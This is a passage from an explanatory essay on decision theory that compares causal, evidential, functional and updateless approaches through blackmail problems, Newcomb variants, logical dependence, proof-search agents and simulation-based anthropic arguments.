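In Retro Blackmail, nothing the system does can causally affect the researcher's decision. If he looked at the code again, or if the system could send him proof that it had installed the patch, the patch would help cause his decision, and a CDT system would install it. A system that could publish its current code in a way others trusted could therefore protect itself from most blackmailers. To blackmail such a system, the researcher would have to avoid looking at the published code, and the system would have to know that he was avoiding it.

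Whether the program should accept the patch also depends on how the researcher makes his prediction. Suppose he runs the old code in a simulation so detailed that the program cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real system. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch causes the researcher to abandon his plan when he sees the result. Suppose also that the program cares about the real system's money and expects its counterpart to decline the patch. Accepting then saves $100 million if the program is the simulation and costs $50 million if it is the real system, so even under CDT it should accept if it thinks the chance of being the simulation is more than one in three. This argument fails if the researcher instead predicts by studying the code and reasoning about it, as Soares and Fallenstein's researcher could, because there is then no simulation for the program to be in.

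This kind of blackmail must be very rare among people. An old friend may guess which resolutions you will make and whether you will keep them, but nobody has a copy of you from last year to consult. Software leaves much better records, such as backups and earlier releases, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with access to the original code could set up a problem of this kind. Old code becomes a poorer guide as the system learns what the blackmailer cannot reproduce. A cautious blackmailer might then give up, but a risk-neutral one would need to be only a little over 60% sure of being paid, as in the original virus case.

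Defenders of CDT can accept the whole story and deny that the system makes a mistake. By the time the system considers the patch, the researcher already has the old code. The system may regret having started out with such code, but nothing it does now can change what he concludes from it. It also has no false beliefs about what will happen, since it correctly expects him to conclude that it would pay.

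This answer fits a view of binding that some causal theorists hold. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. On this view, an agent in Newcomb's problem should commit to taking one box while the predictor is still gathering information, but should take both if it first considers the problem afterwards. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will give you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next day that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, and by the next day you either have the money or you don't. Burgess concludes that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

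Retro Blackmail requires the defender to go further. In the toxin puzzle, forming the intention brings in the money, but here a follower of CDT sees no benefit even in forming the intention to refuse the researcher, because the researcher's information is older than any intention it could form now. A critic will reply that the system treats its own answer as open and the old code's answer as fixed, although it knows that both come from the same reasoning. The defender can say that it should, since only its own answer is up to the system. They disagree about whether an agent should take logical dependence into account when it has no causal influence.

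The programmers are in a different position because they wrote the code that the researcher is reading. Building a system that refuses blackmail would have caused him to predict a refusal, which CDT counts as a benefit. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a follower of CDT designing an agent for their original blackmail problem would design one that refuses. The same holds for Retro Blackmail if the designers anticipate it. By CDT's own standard, the designers should not give the system CDT and rely on it to fix the problem later.

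## How policy selection computes an answer

Designers who want a system to refuse blackmail from the start could build policy selection into it. A system that uses policy selection goes through four steps:

1. It lists every policy it could follow.
2. It works out each policy's expected utility under the prior, counting what would happen after every possible observation.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility.
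4. It looks up the entry for what it has actually observed and does what the entry says.

Only the last step uses the observation, so the system can do the earlier steps before or after the observation. If a demand arrives before it has chosen a policy, the system can still work out which policy looks best from the prior and follow that policy.

In the shop owner's problem, the blackmailer again demands $1,000, threatens her with a $3,000 loss, and predicts people's responses correctly nine times out of ten. She therefore receives a demand with probability 0.9 if her policy is to pay and 0.1 if it is to refuse.

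| Policy | Average loss from demands | Average loss when none arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send | 0.9 × $1,000 | 0.1 × $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay when threatened | 0.9 × $1,000 | $0 | $900 |
| Pay only when not threatened | 0.1 × $3,000 | 0.9 × $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Never send | 0.1 × $3,000 | $0 | $300 |

She picks "never send". If a demand comes, she looks up the entry for it and refuses.

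### The formula

MacDermott and colleagues write this kind of choice as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, which is the same thing as its policy when it has only one decision to make. With π for a policy and π(x) for the action it assigns to the observation x, the formula can stand beside the two older ones:

EDT: choose the action a with the highest E[U | Act = a, Obs = x]

CDT: choose the action a with the highest E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

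Policy selection: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | do(Policy = π)], then take the action π(x)

The "do" now sets the whole policy as if from outside, and everything that depends on the policy changes with it, including what a predictor expects. Why a policy should have any bearing on a prediction already made needs a separate argument. MacDermott and colleagues also describe an evidential version, which conditions on the policy instead of using the "do". They think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

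Unlike the old formulas, the new one has the agent choose a policy rather than an action, and it leaves out the term Obs = x. MacDermott and colleagues warn that an agent needs both changes. Suppose the shop owner compares all four policies but first conditions on the demand having arrived. The probability of a demand is now 1 whatever her policy is. The two policies that pay cost her $1,000 and the two that refuse cost her $3,000, so she pays, just as she would if she were choosing an action. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning on the observation gives a different result from choosing an action that way. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

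Leaving out the observation while still having the agent choose an action rather than a policy would not work either, because its action could not depend on what it saw. The agent would have to decide once and for all whether to carry an umbrella.

Step 2 also assumes that every policy on the list has definite consequences, which can fail if the problem is described carelessly. For example, in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take just that one. One policy on the list is to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. Whatever the predictor expects of an agent with this policy, she will be wrong, so she cannot also be right 99% of the time. Meacham forbids such policies. MacDermott and colleagues, like Drescher, instead have the predictor forecast what the agent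 would do on seeing a full box. That forecast is about one entry in the policy, and it can be correct whether or not the agent ever sees a full box.

### A test for blackmail

The shop owner's table has four rows, but the rows that send money to nobody in particular are plainly bad, so the real choice is between paying demands and refusing them. A short calculation settles it for any threat of this kind. Let d be the amount demanded and h the harm that follows a refusal. Let a be the probability that the agent receives the threat if its policy is to pay, and b the probability that it receives the threat if its policy is to refuse. Then

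expected loss from a policy of paying = a × d

expected loss from a policy of refusing = b × h

Refusing is better when b × h < a × d, or equivalently, when b < a × d/h. If paying would bring the blackmailer back for more, d should include the later payments. If he might not carry out the threat, h should be correspondingly smaller.

| Case | Demand d | Harm h | Threat if the policy is to pay (a) | Refuse if b is below |
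|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | $1,000 | $3,000 | 90% | 30% |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 100% | 66.7% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 0.1% |

The stock-trading system should refuse even if the researcher would deploy his virus against more than half of the systems that refuse, but the victim of Mechanical Blackmail should refuse only if the blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse. The payment is so small compared with what she would lose that refusing has no advantage if the blackmailer threatens even one in a thousand of those people.

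Policy selection therefore limits how much a blackmailer can get, but it does not make an agent immune to blackmail. A victim who decides after updating will pay any demand smaller than h, while one who uses policy selection will pay only demands smaller than (b/a) × h. If the blackmailer in the mechanical case mistakenly threatened 1% of refusers, he could get up to $10,000 from a victim who selects policies, and up to nearly $1,000,000 from one who follows CDT or EDT.

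Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment. Refusing then loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses, even when she is holding a letter that she knows the blackmailer sent by mistake. They also say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but with their payoffs, refusing would then lose only $110 on average. The printed figure is probably a slip for 0.11%, at which refusing would lose $1,100 and she should pay.

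If a blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of what he expects them to do, a and b are equal and cancel. Policy selection then gives the same answer as deciding after updating, and the agent should pay whenever the demand is less than the harm.

An agent may not know which kind of blackmailer it is dealing with. Suppose the trading system thinks it equally likely that the researcher can read its code perfectly and that he can't read it and will deploy the virus anyway. Then a is 100% and b is 50%, which is below two thirds, so the system should refuse. It expects to lose $75 million by refusing and $100 million by paying. If it thought there was a 70% chance that the researcher couldn't read its code, it would expect to lose $105 million by refusing, so it should pay.

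The system could do even better if the message revealed which kind of researcher had sent it. A policy can give different responses to different messages, so the system could refuse the researcher who reads code and pay the one who doesn't. The researcher who reads code would then not blackmail it. If the two kinds of researcher are again equally likely, the system's expected loss would fall to $50 million.

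### Messages that threaten nothing

The inequality does not apply to Evidential Blackmail, because there the harm does not depend on whether the system pays. The system must go back to the four steps. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, a system that would pay, and so hears from the researcher whenever there is no scandal, has an expected loss of:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

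A system that would refuse has an expected loss of:

0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The scandal contributes $0.6 million to both totals, so a policy of paying only adds a cost. The termite letter works the same way. If the rumour has a 50% chance of being true, an owner who would pay loses $500,500 on average and one who would refuse loses $500,000.

Paying is never the better policy in these cases, however accurate the researcher is, because the payment never buys anything. If the researcher predicts the system's response correctly only 90% of the time, a system that would pay gets the message slightly less than 90% of the time and loses about $90.3 million on average, while one that would refuse still loses $0.6 million. A system that follows EDT, by contrast, would pay a very accurate researcher and refuse a less accurate one. Without needing a special rule for either case, policy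 selection recommends refusing a threat only if refusal makes it rare enough, and never recommends paying for good news.

### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT1, did not choose a policy. McAllister sets out the difference between it and its successor, UDT1.1. Both versions rely on a function M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". It supplies the probability that the world would have a certain history E if the program behaved in a certain way. Adding up over all the histories, the two versions are:

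UDT1: on input x, return the output y with the highest Σ M(x, y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: find the mapping f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(x)

UDT1 already avoids conditioning on its input. The x in its formula only identifies which output the program is considering, and does not rule out histories in which the program receives some other input. A shop owner who used UDT1 would therefore refuse the blackmailer, as long as she expects to keep her money when no demand arrives.

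A problem arises when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. Dai describes such a case in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of old mailing-list posts. You learn that someone has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

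Suppose both copies use UDT1. The copy with number 1 considers what would happen if it returned A, which depends on what the other copy returns for number 2. If p is the probability that the other copy returns A, then A is worth $10 × (1 − p) and B is worth $10 × p. The other copy makes the same comparison. If each has the same expectations about the other, they return the same answer and get nothing. If p is one half, the options tie, and if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A. Believing that the two outputs always match doesn't help, because a copy would then expect to get nothing whichever letter it returned.

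UDT1.1 compares four mappings instead:

| Output on number 1 | Output on number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two mappings that pay $10 are still tied. But neither copy has used its number yet, so both are doing the same calculation and will break the tie in the same way. If they pick the mapping that comes first in alphabetical order, the copy with number 1 returns A and the copy with number 2 returns B.

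UDT1 can also fail when there is no tie. In an example of Demski's, an agent presses a red or a green button, then loses its memory of having done so and chooses again. It knows the rules, and on the second occasion it also knows that this is the second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that it presses green on the other occasion, green is worth $10 × p and red is worth $5 × (1 − p), so UDT1 presses red whenever p is below one third. An agent that expects itself to press red may therefore do so both times, confirming its expectation. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times. Demski notes that the problem arises only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, a single output would cover both, and UDT1 would also press green.

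The agent's counterpart may exist only in a simulation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a variant in which an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if its choice differs from what a simulation of it would choose after seeing the coin land the other way. UDT1 may choose $10 because it expects its simulated counterpart to choose $10, but UDT1.1 chooses $20.

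FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares write it, resembles UDT1 in this respect. On seeing x, the agent considers what would follow if its decision function returned a given action for x, and it leaves the function's other outputs to its own beliefs. Their calculation for the transparent boxes shows how this works. The agent, Fiona, sees that both boxes are full. She uses q for the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the values of her two options are:

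take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10 × q

take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 × q

She has seen a full box, yet both sums include possibilities in which the box is empty. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing one output at a time therefore does not amount to updating. An agent that selected a whole policy would not need q, because it would choose what to do about an empty box in the same calculation. Its policy would be to take both boxes if the second was empty and only the second if it was full. That policy is worth $990,010.

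Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind whatever the value of q, so the shortcut doesn't cause a problem here. In Dai's game with the numbered copies, it would cause the same problem that UDT1 has. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies. They use single actions because the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which they discuss.

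### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule, that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, also selects among plans by their expected utility under the agent's earlier beliefs. Each plan is a strategy for every decision problem the agent might face, so it covers more problems than the policies in most of the examples.

The wider scope makes a difference when one problem depends on what the agent would do in another. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent will meet either this mind reader, with probability r, or Newcomb's predictor, with probability s, and both are infallible. The agent will take one box if it considers Newcomb's problem alone, but if it chooses a strategy for both meetings, it must also count the million it might get from the mind reader. Taking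 one box has an expected value of s × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of s × $1,000 + r × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the better strategy if r is more than 99.9% of s.

Policy selection also gives this answer if the agent's list of observations includes which of the two people it has met. The two rules then differ only in the beliefs they start from. Meacham uses the agent's initial beliefs, so the answer depends heavily on what counts as initial. An agent that has known the contents of both boxes since it came into existence has no earlier beliefs that would favor taking one box. To favor taking one box, it would need to use probabilities it never held. The definition of policy selection does not specify whether it may do this, since it requires only a prior from before the observations in question.

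Meacham's theory also has no counterpart to Dai's logical dependence. Its causal and evidential versions correspond roughly to what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT and updateless EDT.

### Can policy selection do worse?

Soares and Fallenstein's argument that policy selection has the advantage over conditioning on observations is easy to turn into a proof. Any agent that decides after updating would respond in some way to each possible observation, and those responses together form a policy. That policy is on the list in step 1, and the policy that a policy-selecting agent picks in step 3 has at least as high an expected utility as everything on the list. In the shop owner's table, the updating agent's policy is the row "pay when threatened".

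The same reasoning covers any other way of deciding, including switching between EDT and CDT depending on the day of the week. It also shows why an agent that selects policies has no reason to avoid information. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of EDT facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the money leads her to take both boxes and the predictor knows it. An agent that selects policies can still choose any policy that ignores what is in the boxes. Being able to see only adds policies to its list, so it can't lower the best expected utility, provided that nobody treats the agent differently for being able to see.

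The proof compares average results calculated from the prior. The chosen policy can still do worse on a particular occasion, since a refuser whom the blackmailer has misjudged loses $3,000 where a payer would have lost $1,000. It can also do worse on average if the prior is mistaken. Suppose the shop owner believes that the blackmailer threatens 10% of refusers, but he really threatens half of them. She still refuses, and refusers lose $1,500 on average, while payers lose $900. The proof also doesn't account for the amount of computation required, which can be enormous because the list of policies grows so fast.

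The argument also requires each policy to have one expected utility, no matter who follows it or how they came to choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They say that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair problems, so long as the agent's beliefs are accurate. A problem in which someone gives agents $1,000,000 because they follow EDT is not fair, and an agent that selects policies may well get nothing in it, even if it behaves just as a follower of EDT would.

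Fairness is harder to define than this example suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on actions, yet Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. No policy is better than any other for her, because the copy will do whatever she does. She loses because the same policy has different results for different agents, not because policy selection missed a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to Fiona into an equivalent one that is unfair to another agent.

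Dai found violations of the condition that do not single out any particular theory. In one, a predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and expects the agent to take one box only if the simulated agent has chosen one box by then. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps in which to decide. If it takes one box after thinking for longer than the simulation ran, the predictor will have expected it to take both. Two agents with the same policy can therefore get different amounts because one thinks faster. In another example, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in each of a million boxes except the one he expects the agent to choose, so the agent does well if its calculation is hard to anticipate. Dai concludes that many properties of a calculation besides its final output can affect the world, whereas the four steps compare only outputs.

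If a problem does satisfy the condition, policy selection also avoids the instability that leads followers of CDT and EDT to rewrite themselves. Demski proves this for UDT1.1, assuming that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour that results from it. Under this assumption, it is fair to punish an agent for walking east, but not for being a program written in C++. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting, and therefore has the same expected utility. So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The trading system, for instance, gains nothing by installing a patch that makes it refuse demands, because it can refuse them without the patch.

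Demski does not find this very satisfying. UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so the proof works without showing that an agent can trust decisions it has yet to work out. Real agents can't settle every entry in advance and have to do some thinking when a situation arises. UDT1 is closer to this because it considers one output at a time, but its proof needs the extra assumption that the agent never gets stuck in a trap like the one with the red and green buttons.

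## How the policy is linked to the prediction

The test for blackmail depends on the probability of a threat if the agent's policy is to pay (a) and the probability if its policy is to refuse (b), but the four steps don't include a way to find these probabilities. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher predicts the system from an old copy of its code. A system that considers only what its policies cause treats a and b as equal, so it pays him, as it would pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that policy selection also needs an account of what else would be different if the policy were different.

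### Logical dependence

They propose letting the prediction vary with the policy even though the policy does not cause it. This idea is the other half of Dai's UDT, and they credit it to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The old code and the present system run the same procedure on the same question, so their outputs are logically dependent and must match.

When the system considers refusing, it should suppose that the procedure outputs "refuse" wherever anyone runs it or works out its output. The researcher then foresees the refusal and doesn't deploy the virus. If the procedure outputs "pay", he deploys it. So a is 100%, b is zero, and the system refuses.

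The same reasoning leads an agent to cooperate with its exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because, unlike a CDT agent, it gives no weight to the impossible outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

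### Setting a node in a graph

Pearl represents causation as a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A CDT agent sets the node for its action and traces the consequences along the arrows. Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt to make UDT precise adds a node for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on that output. In Retro Blackmail, one arrow runs to the researcher's prediction and another to the system's own response. The agent sets the output node to each policy in turn, calculates the expected utility, and picks the policy with the highest.

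This is easy once somebody has drawn the graph, but nobody knows how to draw it in general. CDT has part of the same problem. A detailed description of a computer includes transistors but no single item called "the action", and it may be unclear where the agent ends if its program runs on several machines. UDT must also find algorithms in the physical description and recognise when two machines run the same one. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it could still recognise the match if one program were disguised or written in a different programming language.

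Even a reliable way of finding copies would not be enough to draw the graph. The opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time is not a copy, but the graph still needs an arrow to his action from the agent's algorithm and another from the random event that decides whether he matches. A blackmailer with a rough model of the system is even harder to represent. His reasoning may follow the system's quite closely without containing its algorithm, and there is no general rule for how much his conclusion should change when the algorithm's output changes.

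### Searching for proofs

The other attempt does without a graph. It treats the whole environment as a program, E(), that contains the agent's program, A(), and calculates the outcome. The question is then what follows mathematically from A() having a certain output. To answer it, the algorithm looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
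2. For each policy in turn, check whether there is a proof that if A() outputs this policy, E() gives this outcome.
3. If there is, choose that policy and stop.
4. If no policy has such a proof, repeat with the next outcome. If the outcomes run out, choose the policy that comes first alphabetically.

In Retro Blackmail the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse. Soares and Fallenstein leave out the chance to install a patch, which the algorithm does not need. The algorithm starts with 0 and looks for a proof that Pay leads to it. If A() outputs Pay, the researcher works this out from his copy and deploys the virus, so the outcome is −100 and there is no proof that it is 0. The algorithm then checks Refuse. If A() outputs Refuse, the researcher works that out too and leaves the system alone. This reasoning amounts to a proof that the outcome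 is 0, so the algorithm chooses Refuse without moving on to −100.

The algorithm doesn't need a list of which parts of the world are copies of the agent, because any proof about the outcome already accounts for them. However, it has to determine whether a proof exists, which no computer program can do in every case. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a program that can be run.

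But it fails as a definition whenever chance affects the outcome. Suppose the researcher misreads the code one time in a hundred, at random. Refusing then usually leads to 0 but sometimes to −150, and paying usually leads to −100 but sometimes to 0, so no particular outcome can be proved for either policy. The algorithm then picks the alphabetically first policy, which is Pay. Even when nothing is random, there may be no proof to find, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove every truth. Soares and Fallenstein think this may well happen if the researcher is also searching for proofs about what the system will do.

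A stranger failure occurs with a program whose whole code is "output Low". The environment gives 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, so High would be the best output. But Peano arithmetic can prove that the program does not output High or Med, and in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that outputting Med leads to 3, and it can prove the same of High for 3, 1 or any other value. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it concludes that Med is best.

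This cannot mislead an agent that uses the algorithm to make its own choice. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent does not pay. It then also proves that paying leads to 0. On finding that proof the agent would pay, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. (If the agent first finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, it gets the best outcome anyway.) Soares and Fallenstein still find it troubling that the algorithm misjudges other programs. They wonder what it means to ask what would happen if "output Low" chose High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

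To handle chance, one could replace the proofs with probabilities and condition on A() having a particular output. But that brings back an old difficulty with EDT. An agent certain that it will not output High cannot condition on doing so, and one that is only nearly certain may condition on something bizarre. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. When it conditions on taking that action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so it may rate the best action below a worse one.

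### Supposing what is mathematically impossible

A program has only one output for a given input. If it refuses when the demand arrives, it is mathematically impossible for that same program to pay when the demand arrives. Logical dependence seems to require counterpossibles, which are claims about what would happen if something impossible were true. Schwarz thinks we have no good theory of such suppositions.

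One of his worries comes from how mathematicians use conditionals with impossible antecedents. To prove that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one, derive a contradiction, and accept that the contradiction would be true if the supposition were. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then any conclusion follows from supposing that it recommends taking two, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

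Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. While the agent supposes that FDT has a different output, it presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Its probabilities are then logically inconsistent. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem that James Joyce uses to support CDT, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

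His remaining worry is about what else to change when we suppose that FDT gave a different answer to one decision problem. If its answer to another problem would also change, FDT might recommend an act in the first problem because a different act would be useful in the second.

People do seem to reason sensibly about some counterpossibles. In their paper, Soares and Fallenstein mention the open question of whether P = NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and our reasoning would still seem right after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. By the ordinary rules of logic, however, the claim that encryption would fail would then be no truer than the claim that it would become unbreakable. The example gives some reason to hope for a theory of counterpossibles, but it does not provide one.

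In comments on a critique of FDT, Demski concedes that the difficulty looks bad enough to justify rejecting FDT if any other approach could avoid it, but doubts that any can. Demski had argued that CDT faces the same problem because physics is mathematics, but withdrew the argument after a commenter replied that one can ask what would happen if a physical system were suddenly in a different state without supposing any mathematics to be false. CDT therefore has an advantage here. Working out what an action would cause may be hard, but it does not require supposing that a calculation has a different result.

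### Which predictions depend on the agent

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that a predictor can be right more often than not without running anything like your algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, she might only know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or she might paint a box your favourite colour because she knows you will struggle not to pick it up. FDT then seems to treat her success as a mere statistical regularity and to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill objects that most ways of making such a prediction are like this, and that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

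Demski replies that some logical dependence may remain. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it influences how they reason about the boxes. If you reasoned differently, they might too, though that may not be enough to change the prediction. Demski also thinks taking both boxes may be right when the predictor's methods are this crude.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) agrees about crude predictors, but defends CDT. Neal describes a facility where a predictor examines people and uses statistical patterns to guess what they will do. Such a predictor could realistically be accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but Neal argues that people should take both.

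If this is right, it greatly limits the advantage of refusing blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer writes to every shop owner in a town because 90% of them pay. His prediction that each owner will pay is right 90% of the time, but an owner who would refuse gets the same letter as everyone else. Her policy makes almost no difference to his statistics, so a and b are practically equal and she should pay the $1,000. To decide whether to refuse, she needs to know how he made his prediction as well as how often he is right.

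MacAskill also argues that FDT's recommendations change too abruptly. If a physical process, like the lesion that causes smoking, affects both people's choices and the contents of the opaque box, FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually changes until it is a sophisticated predictor, FDT recommends taking only the opaque box. At some point, a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

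Demski answers that every theory based on expected utility has thresholds. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change can reverse their order. The reply works well if the agent is unsure how to classify the process. If the prediction depends on the agent's choice in the relevant way and is 99% accurate, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. If it doesn't depend on the choice in that way, taking one box is worth $1,000 less. The agent should therefore take one box once it gives the dependence a probability above about 0.1%. At that threshold the two options are equally good, so an error there loses nothing. But if there is a sharp boundary and the agent knows exactly where it is, the advantage of taking one box over taking both jumps by $980,000 as soon as the process crosses it. Demski's comparison doesn't remove that jump, because that would require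 dependence to come in degrees.

There may be no definite boundary between running the same algorithm and running different ones. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill concludes that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret them.

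A defender of logical dependence could say that the notation doesn't matter in this example, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whatever the minus sign means. The objection is more serious if we allow more elaborate interpretations, since almost any complicated process runs almost any algorithm under some interpretation. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent considering a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too. Demski agrees that a good account of computation must exclude such matches, but thinks we need such an account anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer. Demski adds that agents might treat logical counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities. That would let an agent decide without settling the facts, but two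 agents facing the same blackmailer could then disagree about whether refusing would have kept him away.

### Being the simulation

An agent may be able to avoid these questions if it cannot tell whether it is the real agent or a simulation that the predictor is running. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study how far this uncertainty can lead a CDT agent to follow the policy that is best ex ante, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks each possibility equally likely. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. Counting only what its choice causes, the agent therefore expects taking one box to be better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

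These odds would also protect the trading system in Retro Blackmail if the researcher simulated it, since a chance of more than one in three was enough.

With a less accurate predictor, it is harder to say how likely the agent is to be a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and predicts that the agent will do what the simulation did, so she is right 75% of the time. There is one copy of the agent if the coin lands heads and there are two if it lands tails. Some philosophers would keep the probability of tails at one half, which makes the agent's chance of being the simulation one in four. Others would give each of the three possible copies the same probability, which makes it one in three. A follower of CDT should take one box on either view, with an expected gain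 of $249,250 on the first and about $332,700 on the second.

Cooper and colleagues use a general form of the second view, known as thirding. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that CDT with thirding always permits the policy that is best according to the prior if everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this still holds when the dependence is looser. They describe the dependence with a function that maps the agent's probability of choosing each action to the other party's probabilities.

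This function determines whether one can treat the other party as someone who runs simulations. A fixed number of simulations can reproduce the function exactly only if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If it is merely continuous, so that small changes in the agent's probabilities never cause sudden jumps in the other party's, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, with a definite slope everywhere, simulations can reproduce the effects of small changes in the agent's policy, and CDT permits the best policy. These results also assume that the random choices are independent of each other.

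Permitting the best policy does not mean requiring it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who has to choose twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

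F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

If Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6, Dorothea could be any of six simulations or the real Dorothea, so thirding would make her 6/7 likely to be a simulation. CDT would then permit three policies. She could always defect, which is worth about 2.08 on average, or cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 and is the best she can do. She could also cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy of all. If she expects to follow that policy, no choice looks better to her than any other.

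Uncertainty about being a simulation cannot fix every case. A predictor might treat an agent that is certain to refuse very differently from one with even the slightest chance of paying, so that the function jumps. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some functions with jumps, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities to being a simulation makes CDT permit the best policy. "Reasonable" here means, roughly, that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that may exist, and does not think it might be in a situation that never occurs.

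Their results also assume a function without explaining where it comes from. They evaluate policies by conditioning on them, as EDT would, and do not explain why the other party's behaviour varies with the agent's. So a follower of CDT who accepts the simulation argument still has to decide which correlations to treat as simulations, and the blackmailer who relies on a town's statistics remains a difficult case.

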